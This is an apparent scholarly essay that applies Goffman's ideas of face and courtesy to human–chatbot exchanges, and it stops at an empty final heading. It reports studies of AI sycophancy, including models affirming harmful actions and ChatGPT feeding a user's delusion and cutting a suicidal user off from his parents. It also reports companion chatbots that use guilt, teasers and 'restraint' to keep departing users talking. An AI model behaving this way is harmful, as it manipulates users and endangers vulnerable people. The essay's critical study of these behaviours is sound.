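If most requests are blunt, the office worker's fear of becoming rude may matter more than the assistant's feelings. Chao Liu of Beijing Normal University and four other researchers addressed this fear in 2026. Gu, Chen and colleagues propose in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* that habits people form with assistants carry over into how they treat each other. They call this norm leakage. It would run in the opposite direction to the effect Reeves and Nass had proposed, in which people treat computers with the manners they use with each other.

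The article is theoretical, and its main evidence comes from a series of studies by Tey and colleagues with a total of 1,261 participants. All participants talked to GPT-4, but some believed it was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex. Those who believed it was an AI used more demanding language and showed less positive emotion. Afterwards, they also judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, whether or not their evaluation was public.

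The difference in harshness was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who had talked to the "AI" would be the harsher judge about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The design shows that believing a partner is an AI affects later judgments, but not that blunt language is the reason, because participants weren't assigned to be blunt or polite. The people in the AI group also enjoyed themselves less, which could have made them judge more harshly. To test the language itself, researchers would have to tell everyone they were talking to an AI, ask half to be courteous, and then compare how the two groups treated a stranger.

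Gu and colleagues also cite an economic game with 4,171 participants, in which people cooperated less with one another after meeting bots that had refused to cooperate. Those participants were reacting to bad treatment, whereas assistants are more likely to be too accommodating. The researchers acknowledge that the effects they review are mostly short-term and that nobody knows how large they are in everyday life.

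### How assistants come to apologize, and whether it works

A language model first learns to continue text that people have written. In such text, a complaint about a mistake often leads to an apology, so the model is likely to produce "I'm sorry" when a user objects, even if no one has scripted the apology. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its replies, and raters tend to prefer agreeable ones. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) lists three common occasions for an apology: the model lacks the information it needs, a safety rule stops it from answering, or the user points out an error.

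An assistant may apologize even when the complaint is unfair. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models abandoned their positions when users pressed them. A person has a reason to hold out in such a dispute, because apologizing means admitting fault and losing some face. If an assistant apologizes to everyone who objects, users can't tell from its apologies which objections were right.

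Ashktorab and colleagues tested which apologies people prefer from chatbots. They showed 162 participants conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user, in which the chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong, invented a scholarly reference or gave sexist career advice. Participants then chose between two apologies. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry" and the correction. An explanatory one gave the cause, such as a failure to allow for the time zone. An empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described the trouble the mistake might have caused.

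To rank the three from 1,326 such choices, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each apology a score $\lambda$ such that

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{e^{\lambda_i} + e^{\lambda_j}}$$

If two apologies have equal scores, people should choose each half the time, and the further apart the scores are, the more lopsided the choices should be.

Overall, people liked explanatory apologies most and rote ones least. For the sexist advice, they preferred the empathic apology, and the explanation did no better than a bare "I'm sorry". For the invented reference, they had no clear preference. People often complained that both of the longer apologies contained unnecessary information, while those who chose the rote version mostly liked that it was short.

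This experiment can't show that an apology restores trust, because every version contained one. The researchers asked whether participants would trust the chatbot next time, but they asked about each kind of mistake, not each kind of apology. They also didn't measure forgiveness. The script had Alice reply "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" whichever apology the participant chose.

Research on robots is more informative about trust. According to the review in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a robot that apologizes and accepts blame tends to keep more trust than one that denies fault, and a denial can be worse than no response. But apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as mistakes accumulate, and trust falls especially sharply when a robot breaks a promise. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites similar results, along with a study in which robots that showed they had improved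 earned more trust than they had at the start.

These findings suggest where Goffman's split between a blameworthy self and a reformed one fails. In the explanatory apology for sexist advice, the chatbot follows this pattern almost literally, calling its assumption biased and tracing it to stereotypes in its training data. But across the three scenarios, 12.4 percent of participants who rejected an explanatory apology said that it shifted the blame or made excuses.

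Their objection makes sense, because the two halves belong to different parties. A company chose the training data, and a program that played no part in the choice expresses regret for it. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, about three in ten participants said the people behind the chatbots were responsible. The reformed half is also hard to identify. An assistant may keep notes on earlier chats, but one user's complaint does not normally lead to the model being retrained, so it may make the same mistake tomorrow and apologize just as warmly.

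However, participants who thought that chatbots had less capacity to think, plan or tell right from wrong were modestly more likely to choose the empathic apology. If people valued an apology for the remorse behind it, these participants should have been least drawn to this version, which expressed the most remorse. They may have liked having someone's inconvenience acknowledged, whether or not the chatbot could be sorry. In that case, the apology serves the user's face even if the chatbot has no self to split into guilty and repentant parts.

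### One apology, turn by turn

The exchange about sexist career advice shows whose face each turn protects. Because the researchers wrote both sides, it illustrates the form such exchanges take but not what a particular user felt.

Alice says she doesn't know what career to pursue, and the chatbot asks what interests her. The question implies that her preferences are worth knowing, which supports her face. When she answers that she likes problem solving and working in teams, she takes a line as a capable person with particular strengths.

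The chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. Nothing is wrong with either job, but the worst possible reading is that the chatbot ignored what Alice had told it and based its suggestions on her sex. She responds to that reading by asking, "Would you make those same suggestions if I were a boy?" This is what Goffman calls a challenge, and it defends her face. Phrasing it as a question also leaves the chatbot room to explain itself, as a tactful person would do for another. She adds that she is interested in engineering, which tells the chatbot how to put things right.

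In the empathic version, the chatbot then says it is so sorry and that biased recommendations "can limit people's choice in unfair ways". The apology protects Alice by withdrawing the slight and confirming that she was right to object, although one participant thought she was "overly sensitive". A person who apologized this way would lose some face, but this chatbot gives up nothing that it had shown it valued in the conversation. It then lists several fields of engineering as a small act of compensation.

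Alice says that sounds right and thanks the chatbot. In Goffman's corrective interchange, the offender gives the thanks, but here the injured party does. Her words fit a different ritual, in which a customer thanks someone for a service, and they end both rituals at once. Her thanks restores the chatbot's face if it has one. Otherwise, the last turn can protect only her own face, as someone who says thank you.

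### Flattery as face-work for one side

Assistants protect users' face even when no offense has occurred. Researchers call the tendency to agree with and praise users sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues, who developed a sycophancy test called ELEPHANT, define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face. Du and colleagues explain this with the two wants Brown and Levinson described. An assistant protects a user's positive face when it endorses a misguided choice, and their negative face when it withholds a needed correction.

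The word "excessive" matters in this definition because much face-work is harmless. Participants who received advice from a courteous chatbot in *Polite But Boring?* (2026) said its suggestions left them free to choose, and one felt "in charge of my final decision". That chatbot respected their negative face and still gave them advice, which a sycophantic one would have withheld.

According to Gu and colleagues' summary of a *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, eleven models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or harming someone. In preregistered experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right, less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it, and more trusting of that model.

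An assistant that protects a user's face can make the user less inclined to protect anyone else's. Suppose a man has snapped at his sister and asks an assistant whether he was unreasonable. If it tells him that his frustration was understandable and that he was setting a boundary, he saves face without apologizing to her.

Assistants can flatter users without some of the limits that apply between people. Du and colleagues point out that coworkers in a meeting can see a subordinate flattering the boss and may ridicule them both, whereas nobody else ordinarily sees what an assistant tells its user. People can also flatter each other, but users rarely flatter an assistant at length because they would gain nothing by it. Users don't have to uphold the assistant's line in return, so they can get the benefits of Goffman's truce without keeping their side of it.

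An assistant can also flatter users by thanking them. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) lists "Thank you for trusting me" among stock ways to express empathy. An assistant that says this treats the user's trust as a gift, although the user came to it for help. If thanking someone means accepting a debt, as Brown and Levinson thought, the assistant is presenting itself as indebted to the user.

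### Affirmative narration

Over a long conversation, small affirmations can add up to a story about the user. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, call this affirmative narration. They compare it to the "yes, and" rule of improvised theater, in which each actor accepts what the other offers and adds to it. Good improvisers also create tension by resisting one another. Chatbots seldom resist, so Roine and colleagues call their version "yes, and yes".

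The researchers, who are literary scholars, read a few published transcripts closely but did not measure how common the pattern is. One transcript concerns Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter who came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with ChatGPT. When he doubted this because he had not finished high school, ChatGPT cited Leonardo da Vinci and Michael Faraday as evidence that formal education could be a hindrance. When government agencies and security companies ignored his warnings about the discovery, ChatGPT told him that an intelligence agency was probably watching him.

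Each of ChatGPT's replies protected the line Brooks had taken as an inventor, and kept him from being in wrong face, by finding a story that fit each awkward fact. A tactful friend might have let him down gently in the first week. Brooks gave up the belief only after three weeks, when he asked Gemini, which replied that he had seen how convincingly a model can produce a false narrative.

The most serious cases come from lawsuits that families have filed against OpenAI over suicides. Adam Raine, 16, told ChatGPT that only it knew about his previous suicide attempts, and it replied, "Thank you for trusting me with that." When Zane Shamblin, 23, mentioned his parents' worries about him, ChatGPT told him that he owed no one anything and did not have to answer their messages. The families' lawyers selected these excerpts to support their case, and Roine and colleagues take no position on whether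 ChatGPT caused the deaths.

In this exchange, ChatGPT weakened Shamblin's obligations to other people without asking for his loyalty or saying that it needed him. An assistant that always takes the user's side may treat a parent's claim on the user as another imposition to protect the user from, and the parent is not there to respond.

### Debt or deference

Users could respond to an assistant's courtesies as they would to gifts, in which case they should come to feel that they owe it something. They could instead respond as they would to good service, and may then come to expect deference without returning it.

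The clearest evidence that an assistant's displays can move people comes from an experiment in which a chatbot expressed regret for its mistakes. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), 28 participants said they helped the chatbot out of empathy. One would try to comfort it because "I don't want it to be sad". Others refused to comfort it, mostly because they believed a program has no real emotions. Those who comforted it were being considerate, but they didn't say they were doing so in return for anything.

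The logs better support the idea that users expect deference. Most requests are bare. Shao and colleagues found friction in about half of the Claude conversations, and users most often responded by correcting the misunderstanding themselves, as they would with any tool. When Claude refused a request, some users tried to put it under an obligation to comply by stressing how urgent the request was or appealing to emotion.

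But bluntness could also be a sign of ease, since friends drop their pleasantries too, and the logs don't record what users expect. Gu and colleagues hypothesize that people who get used to capable partners with no will of their own may come to find resistance from other people frustrating. The experiments on sycophancy test only part of this. They measured whether people were willing to make amends after an argument, but did not follow them for months to see whether they expected more deference from their friends.

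None of the findings above measures whether users feel indebted to an assistant. A study could give people the same correct answers from two versions of an assistant, one that apologizes, thanks and praises them, and one that does none of these. Each version would then ask for a small favor, such as rating twenty more answers. The researchers would need to count how many people agreed and ask them why, because someone may do an assistant a favor without feeling indebted to it.

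## What happens when users say goodbye: audits and experiments of 2025 and 2026

Many users say goodbye to a chatbot, even though closing the window would end the conversation just as well. De Freitas and his colleagues Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations across three datasets from companion apps. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. According to the Harvard Gazette, users of some apps said goodbye more than half the time after a longer conversation.

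This suggests that some people bring the manners of human conversation to chatbots, though most conversations ended without a farewell. Someone who leaves after two messages may have barely started a conversation that needs closing. People who enjoy talking to chatbots may also be more likely both to talk longer and to say goodbye.

De Freitas studied goodbyes because they matter commercially. When a user says they are leaving, the app has a chance to change their mind, and a company that earns money from engagement has a reason to use it.

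### How six apps replied

The researchers tested five popular companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai) and Flourish, a mental wellness app. In each test they exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that nothing carried over. They collected 200 replies per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative and, if so, which of six tactics it used.

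| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, or refuses permission to leave | 13.4% |
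| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3.2% |

The tactics' shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies combined tactics. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59.0 percent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57.0 percent, Replika to 31.0 percent, Character.AI to 26.5 percent and Chai to 13.5 percent. The average for these five is 37.4 percent. Including Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies, lowers the average to 31.2 percent. In their abstract, the researchers nevertheless applied the 37 percent to all 1,200 farewells, and in their closing discussion they wrote of "nearly half".

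None of these figures measures what a typical user sees. The average gives each app the same weight, however many people use it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked at random from the popular characters on the screen, and a character whom fans like for being possessive will naturally object to a goodbye. The researchers themselves sent what the abstract calls "real farewells", to chatbots they had only just started talking to.

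Some of the replies are rather strange after only four exchanges. "I exist solely for you, remember?" implies an established relationship, which can't have formed by then. In Goffman's terms, the chatbot takes the line of a devoted partner before any partnership exists, and the user has to go along with that line or discredit it.

We also don't know whether anybody intended these replies. Developers may have instructed the chatbots to keep users from leaving, or training may have produced the behavior unintentionally. De Freitas and colleagues left the question open, though Flourish shows that an app can operate without such replies.

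Some AI toys for children behave similarly. The consumer group PIRG tested four toys that contain chatbots for its safety report *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). Two of the toys at times discouraged testers from leaving, according to a passage that the website FlowingData reprinted.

### A scripted goodbye

In May 2025 the researchers ran an experiment to find out whether such replies keep people talking. Their 1,161 participants each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A pop-up then told participants that they would now say goodbye, and they chose one of three farewells, such as "I'm going to head off now." Jessie gave one of six replies, depending on the group to which chance had assigned the participant. After that, participants could press a button to end the conversation, or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. (They earned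 a little more for staying, but learned of this only afterwards.)

Five of the replies used tactics from the audit, with wording taken from real apps. In the sixth, the control, Jessie only wished the participant a calm and peaceful day. The researchers did not test what happens when a chatbot ignores the goodbye.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Words written | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
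| Control: "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and refuses | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |

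All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the control did. The Harvard Gazette reports an increase of up to 14-fold, based on the rise from 0.23 to 3.60 messages. The multiple is large because hardly anyone in the control group wrote anything more. The most effective reply, a teaser, added three or four very short messages and less than a minute and a half.

The control differs from the other five replies in conversational structure as well as emotional tone. "Goodbye and take care" completes a pair of farewells and gives the user nothing to answer. The other five reopen the conversation, most obviously the teaser, which invites the user to ask what the one more thing is. Closing a conversation takes both parties, and in those five replies Jessie did not cooperate. Some of the effect may therefore come from the ordinary urge to finish an exchange. Testing a friendly reply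 that also asked a question, such as "Bye! Any plans for tonight?", would have shown how much of the effect this urge explains.

### Curiosity, anger and the absence of guilt

After the conversation, participants rated how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, using three statements each for enjoyment, curiosity, anger and guilt. De Freitas and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis to test whether the reply changed each feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly also stayed longer.

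Curiosity accounted for some of the extra messages, words and time after the teaser. After the plea ("I exist solely for you"), the effect through curiosity was negative, which the researchers took as a hint that the neediness put people off. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after each of the five replies but not for extra time, perhaps because people stayed only long enough to rebuke Jessie. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increases.

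This seems to count against Goffman's account. The plea appeals most directly to considerateness, but it drew the fewest messages of the five replies. Some participants reported guilt, according to the Harvard Gazette, but feeling guiltier did not make them stay longer.

De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter, because it usually arises between people who are already close. Some Replika users describe "guilt and shame" at abandoning a companion when they delete or neglect their account, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). But lack of closeness can't be the whole explanation. In the advice experiment in *Polite But Boring?*, participants also had no long history with the chatbot, yet they felt guiltier when it let slip a preference about what they should do than when it was polite.

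Another possible explanation is that participants had little reason to blame themselves for deserting Jessie, because the software had told them to say goodbye and supplied the words. All three guilt statements were about "trying to end the conversation", which was part of the participants' task.

Participants rated their feelings after they had finished with Jessie, and this timing may also have affected their answers. Anyone who felt guilty and wrote something kind may have already made amends by then, and someone who had stayed to hear the "one more thing" might have concluded that they must have been curious. One of the guilt statements was "I felt like apologizing to the chatbot", which is closer to what Goffman meant by repair than general remorse is. The researchers averaged it with the other two guilt statements, and responses to the three were closely correlated, so the scale can't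 separate people who wanted to make amends from people who only felt bad.

### Polite replies from people who wanted to leave

Participants' written replies fit Goffman's account better than their reports of how they felt do. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, 50 for each manipulative reply, and sorted the responses into overlapping categories. They classed 42.8 percent as polite, 30.5 percent as curious and 14.8 percent as negative. In 75.4 percent, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. The percentages fit a total of 236 conversations, so the researchers seem to have set some aside. These figures exclude people who left without another word, so they don't show how many participants were polite overall.

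Politeness was most common after "You're leaving already?" (55.3 percent) and the plea (54.2 percent). It was least common after the teaser (22.4 percent), to which everyone responded with curiosity. Even when Jessie grabbed them by the arm, 43.5 percent were polite, and one offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". Jessie asked another participant whether it mattered to them at all, and they answered that it had been "more than enough". But one participant replied to the plea that Jessie was going to "stop existing lol", and another wrote "Sorry that's a little creepy", which the researchers counted as negative although it starts with an apology.

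Goffman wrote that keeping face is ordinarily a condition of interaction and not its objective. People pursue whatever they came for, but in a way that spares everyone's face. This describes many of Jessie's visitors well. Most of them repeated that they wanted to go, but a good number took some care over how they said it. This also makes "engagement" a questionable word for what the researchers measured, because they counted a second goodbye the same way as a new topic. Participants sent less than one message on average after the plea, and many of those messages may have been people finishing the farewell.

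Participants could have been polite without feeling guilty if they met an obligation without feeling it, as Goffman thought people often do. Someone who answers a plea kindly has met the obligation and has no reason to feel guilty. But habit would also produce politeness without guilt. When a waiter says "enjoy your meal", customers sometimes answer "you too" out of habit rather than obligation. One participant's reply to Jessie, "You take care of yourself too", could be the same kind of reflex.

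A mistaken belief that Jessie was human can't explain the politeness either, because the researchers had told participants that they would be talking to an AI companion. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that almost all users realize they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing it doesn't change how the brain responds. Her second claim goes too far. Shechtman and Horowitz's students made far fewer friendly remarks when they believed their partner was a program, so the knowledge may reduce courtesy without removing it.

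To separate obligation from habit, the experiment needed a condition in which people had to leave without replying, because in Goffman's account a blocked routine reveals a rule. Some participants could have been told to press the exit button as soon as Jessie's reply appeared, half of them after the plea and half after the neutral goodbye. If people answer pleas because they are following a rule of considerateness, leaving after the plea should feel worse than leaving after "take care" or a kind word. If they answer out of habit, being unable to reply should bother them only slightly, and about equally in both cases. The instruction to leave would give them an excuse, so this test would probably understate the guilt in both groups.

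The results also show that a clingy chatbot only partly resembles Goffman's street salesman, whose customers may buy to spare him. The plea kept people just 26 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye did, and many of the participants who answered were considerate but still free to leave. A user can tell Jessie that it has been wonderful and then go, whereas a customer can't easily spare the salesman without buying something. The customer may also have to walk away in front of other people, which a user avoids by closing a window.

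The teaser arouses curiosity by withholding information. It doesn't depend on users wanting to spare anyone's feelings, and it worked far better than the appeals that do.

### Longer conversations and the cost to companies

In June 2025 the researchers tested whether a longer conversation makes people easier to keep from leaving. They randomly assigned 1,160 people to chat with the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes, and then to get either the teaser or a neutral goodbye. People who got the teaser again sent more messages, wrote more words and stayed longer, and the length of the conversation made no significant difference. They were also more curious. After the 5-minute chat, their curiosity averaged 68 out of 100, compared with 50 for people who got a neutral goodbye, while enjoyment hardly differed.

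De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the tactics work "even if we do this after just five minutes", but this is true only of the teaser, the one tactic used in the five-minute conversations. An unfinished sentence can make someone curious without a relationship, but a sense of obligation might require one. The researchers acknowledge that longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen appeals to guilt. The study doesn't test the prediction that felt obligation will grow with closeness, because it used only the teaser in the short conversations and because ten more minutes with a stranger creates little closeness.

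Some annoyed participants in the May experiment discussed it on Reddit, calling Jessie "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". One said it reminded him of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her. These comments prompted another experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app called Companiona. A user said they were about to leave, and the chatbot either gave one of the five manipulative replies or said "Okay. That's all for now." Readers then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to warn others about it.

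On a scale of 0 to 100, the intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after the neutral reply, 60 after pressure to respond, 70 after the plea and 74 after the restraint. After "You're leaving already?" and the teaser, it did not differ significantly from its level after the neutral reply. Warnings to others followed the same pattern. Readers were also more inclined to say that the company deserved a lawsuit if its chatbot had pleaded or used restraint, but those averages stayed below 40.

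Reading a chatbot's reply to someone else's goodbye is different from receiving it yourself, and the neutral reply was curt enough that some people may have disliked it too. Still, the plea and the restraint seem bad for business, since they gained less time than the teaser and annoyed people more. Goffman observed that someone who will never deal with the others again is free to take a line that the future will discredit. A street salesman can do this because he doesn't need repeat customers, but a subscription app does.

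### Later evidence on keeping users in conversation

Curiosity does less to keep people in a conversation when they perceive a manipulative intent, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), Harvard's summary of a talk De Freitas gave in April 2026. The Companiona study had already shown that recognizing manipulation isn't always enough to make people resist it. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting the teaser, but readers in the Companiona study rated all five replies, including the teaser, as more manipulative than the neutral one. They apparently noticed the manipulation but didn't hold it against the app.

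The participants in all of these experiments were either strangers to Jessie or readers of a script. Records of long relationships with chatbots exist, but they don't isolate farewells. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes users who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over a few months. After a message from either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These patterns could arise because people find it harder to leave somebody who loves them or seems able to suffer, but also because people simply enjoy romance, or because chatbots make such declarations mostly to users who would have kept talking for a long time anyway.

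Companions can also keep a relationship going without resisting a goodbye. Chen and Hiniker describe one that told a student leaving for school to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. It let him leave, but created an expectation that he would report back. De Freitas's participants had no later conversation with Jessie planned, and a count of messages after the farewell would miss this effect because any guilt the student felt about not reporting back would come hours later.

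*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in AI systems, uses a broader criterion. It instructs an evaluator to flag any uncalled-for tactic that prolongs a conversation or encourages a return visit. The list includes cliffhangers, unresolved threads and guilt-inducing remarks such as "I thought you forgot about me", but also "Let's do it again soon!" Between people, that last phrase is ordinary good manners. A rule that flags all such warmth would catch manipulative tactics, but it would also flag a chatbot that was merely being polite.

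## Whether a chatbot has a face to lose: arguments from 2022 to 2026

People who answer a clingy chatbot politely on their way out act as though it had something to lose. An obvious objection is that it doesn't. The argument behind this objection has three premises:

1. The rule of considerateness protects the feelings and face of the others present.
2. Nobody has a face to protect unless they can feel shame.
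3. A chatbot can't feel shame, or anything else.

If all three are true, considerateness requires nothing of a user toward a chatbot.

This conclusion concerns what users owe, a question Goffman did not try to settle. He described the rules that people hold one another to, and a person can feel bound by a rule even when it protects nobody. So the argument can't show that few users feel guilty or that their guilt is insincere. At most it shows that their guilt is misplaced, like grief over a false report of a death. It also doesn't affect the rule of self-respect, because that rule concerns the user's own face.

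Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) write in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that by far the dominant view is that current language models have no consciousness or emotions. This view supports the third premise. Goffman's own text gives more reason to doubt the second premise.

### A face for the length of a conversation

If Goffman was right that face lies in the flow of events and not in the body, a chatbot might have a face for as long as it keeps up a line. He wrote, without mentioning an inner life, that a person is in face when their line presents a consistent image, the other participants' responses support that image, and impersonal evidence in the situation confirms it.

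Companion characters partly meet the conditions. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help analyze 22,374 discussions from the Reddit forum for Character.AI. One user had grown close to a character whose creator had supplied only a surname. When the user called him by his first name, the character asked who that was, and the user teasingly explained that it was his own name, much as a kind host might help a confused guest. Another user wrote a summary every four messages to remind the character how he was supposed to behave. A less patient user closed the chat immediately when a character contradicted the story he came from.

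The impersonal evidence supports the character less well. Kouros and Papa (2024), in *Digital Mirrors*, list pop-up windows that lead to items for sale among Replika's features. A user who wants the companion to be more than a friend has to buy a subscription. These sales features make the line of a devoted partner difficult to sustain.

A chatbot's face also lacks much of what makes a person's face matter. Goffman noted that people call someone "shameless" if they can take part in their own humiliation without feeling it. On the third premise, this is literally true of a chatbot. It can write that it is mortified, and because Goffman treated displays of emotion as moves in a ritual, the words may affect a user much as a blush would. But people also guard their face because they fear others will show them less consideration in future. If a chatbot disgraces itself with one user, the next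 user will ordinarily know nothing about it.

A chatbot also usually cannot withdraw its respect. A guest insulted by a host can leave and tell their friends, but a chatbot will normally answer the next message, whatever the last one contained. The companion on BIMOBIMO that "blocked" its user only acted out a withdrawal, since she could win it back by sending more messages.

Users' control over the transcript is a more serious problem for the idea of a temporary face. On Character.AI, users can edit a character's messages, delete them or swipe for a different reply. One user in the study by Ma and colleagues recommended telling a character to stop doing something and then deleting the instruction, so that the story would still look immersive. Another edited any reply that was nearly right. If a face lies in the flow of events, a user who can rewrite those events can also rewrite the character's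 face, whereas a dinner host can pretend not to have heard a guest's blunder but can't undo it.

Users don't have to change a character's replies. Someone who leaves an awkward reply in place because changing it would feel like cheating is treating the reply as the character's own. Even then, the character keeps its face only as long as the user allows. Goffman called face a loan from society, but here a single user can withdraw it without anyone else finding out.

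The user's own face has less protection. One user began to cry when a character said it had cheated on them because they "just weren't enough". The user could have deleted the message, but only after reading it.

### Mutual influence and mutual responsibility

Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, draws a distinction that helps describe this imbalance. In interactional reciprocity, each contribution shapes the next. If a researcher proposes a hypothesis, a chatbot can object, the researcher can challenge the objection, and the chatbot can reformulate it. A book can also change a reader's mind, but its text stays the same when the reader argues with it. Denis argues that the exchange with the chatbot is a real conversation, not a simulation of one. A computer that multiplies two numbers has really multiplied them, whereas a simulated storm produces no rain.

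Subjective and normative reciprocity requires more. People who assert or promise something take on commitments that others can hold them to. A chatbot can write "I promise I'll be here tomorrow" without having made a promise. Denis concludes that a conversation can be real even though only one participant is responsible for what they say.

Denis doesn't discuss face, but the distinction shows where the comparison with Goffman holds. Interactional reciprocity is enough for greetings, turn-taking and a consistent line. Repair needs more, because Goffman thought an apology reassures people that the offender is still a responsible participant. A chatbot may answer a user's apology graciously, but that answer doesn't commit anyone to letting the matter drop.

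A person can have a duty to someone who has none in return. Parents owe a newborn a great deal, although nobody can hold a newborn responsible for anything. Their duty depends largely on the newborn's capacity to suffer, so a chatbot's lack of responsibility can't by itself settle whether users owe it anything.

### Playing along with a character

Some users may apologize to a chatbot as a kind of play, while understanding what it is. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, propose that people treat social robots as they treat puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. A visitor to Florence can point at Michelangelo's *David* and correctly call it marble, a statue, or David getting ready to fight Goliath. Similarly, a person can see a robot as a machine, a depiction, or the character it depicts.

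The difference is that a robot's character seems to share the room with us. Clark and Fischer give the example of the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen, who appeared on television in 1964 with his dummy, Charlie McCarthy. Charlie asked Bergen's daughter Candice to go dancing, and she said it was a great idea. She was engaging with Charlie even though she knew her father was working the dummy.

Goffman described the general mechanism in *Frame Analysis* (1974). He used the word "key" for a set of conventions that turns an activity into something modeled on it but that the participants understand to be different. In play-fighting, for example, both parties follow the pattern of fighting but know that nobody is supposed to get hurt. Make-believe is another key. Its characters owe each other the usual courtesies, so an actor playing a dinner guest thanks the host, but that obligation ends with the play.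 If chatting with a companion chatbot is make-believe, apologizing to it is part of the game, but guilt that lasts until the next morning suggests that the user was not only playing.

Clark and Fischer give evidence that people differ in their willingness to play along with a robot and can stop abruptly. In one study, a robot dog greeted people who were about to guide it along a route. One replied "Okay, good, and how are you?", while another waited two seconds and said "Go straight." About half of the visitors to a robot receptionist that exchanged typed messages began with a greeting, and these visitors were also more polite afterward. A Danish woman raised her glass when an English-speaking robot said "Cheers!" A moment later, still smiling at the robot, she spoke to her companions in Danish, which would have been rude had the robot been a person.

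This account explains several things that otherwise look inconsistent. A blunt user of ChatGPT may be declining to play along. The children who said that Robovie had feelings but could be sold may have been thinking of the character in the first answer and the machine in the second. The account also allows for real emotion. About a fifth of 150 women who watched a funeral scene from the film *Steel Magnolias* cried, though they were watching Sally Field deliver lines. A user could feel a pang of guilt toward a character in the same way, without believing that it had been wronged.

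Eng, Yam and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, reply that such distinctions are easy to make in theory but disappear when a robot is in front of us. They compare robots to the actors in a haunted house. Visitors laugh if asked whether the werewolves are real, then scream when one chases them down a corridor. They also cite an experiment in which participants had to switch off a robotic cat, which would erase its memories and personality. When the cat asked whether they were really going to do it, some participants apologized, and others told it that it had to be done.

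Eng and colleagues argue that if people saw only a depiction, they would have no trouble switching it off. But someone playing along would also say "I'm sorry" to the character, so the apology doesn't decide between the two accounts. And visitors who scream at an actor playing a werewolf don't phone the police, which suggests that they haven't entirely forgotten about the actor.

A better test is how people react when they are shown what controls the chatbot. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion named Day, then revealed the hidden goal it had pursued in each conversation. Some participants felt empowered, but others reacted with what the researchers call "puppet-string" disenchantment. Candice Bergen could hardly have felt disenchanted to learn that her father was controlling his dummy, Charlie, so the disappointed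 participants had probably been doing something other than conscious make-believe. Some, though, may have minded the secret agenda more than the reminder that Day was a machine.

Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer make two different claims, one about what robots are and one about how people think of them. The no-face argument depends only on the first. If a companion is a depiction of someone in need, nobody is in need, even if the user believes otherwise. Explaining users' behavior, however, requires the second claim, which appears to be true of some people some of the time.

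*Who's there?*, another reply to Clark and Fischer, argues that people also depict social roles to each other, because their social competence is limited too. This is close to Goffman's own view, and the dinner guest who pretends to be a wine expert is a good example. But when a companion chatbot's act fails, there may be nobody to feel embarrassed, as the guest would.

### Whether courtesy to a chatbot demeans the user

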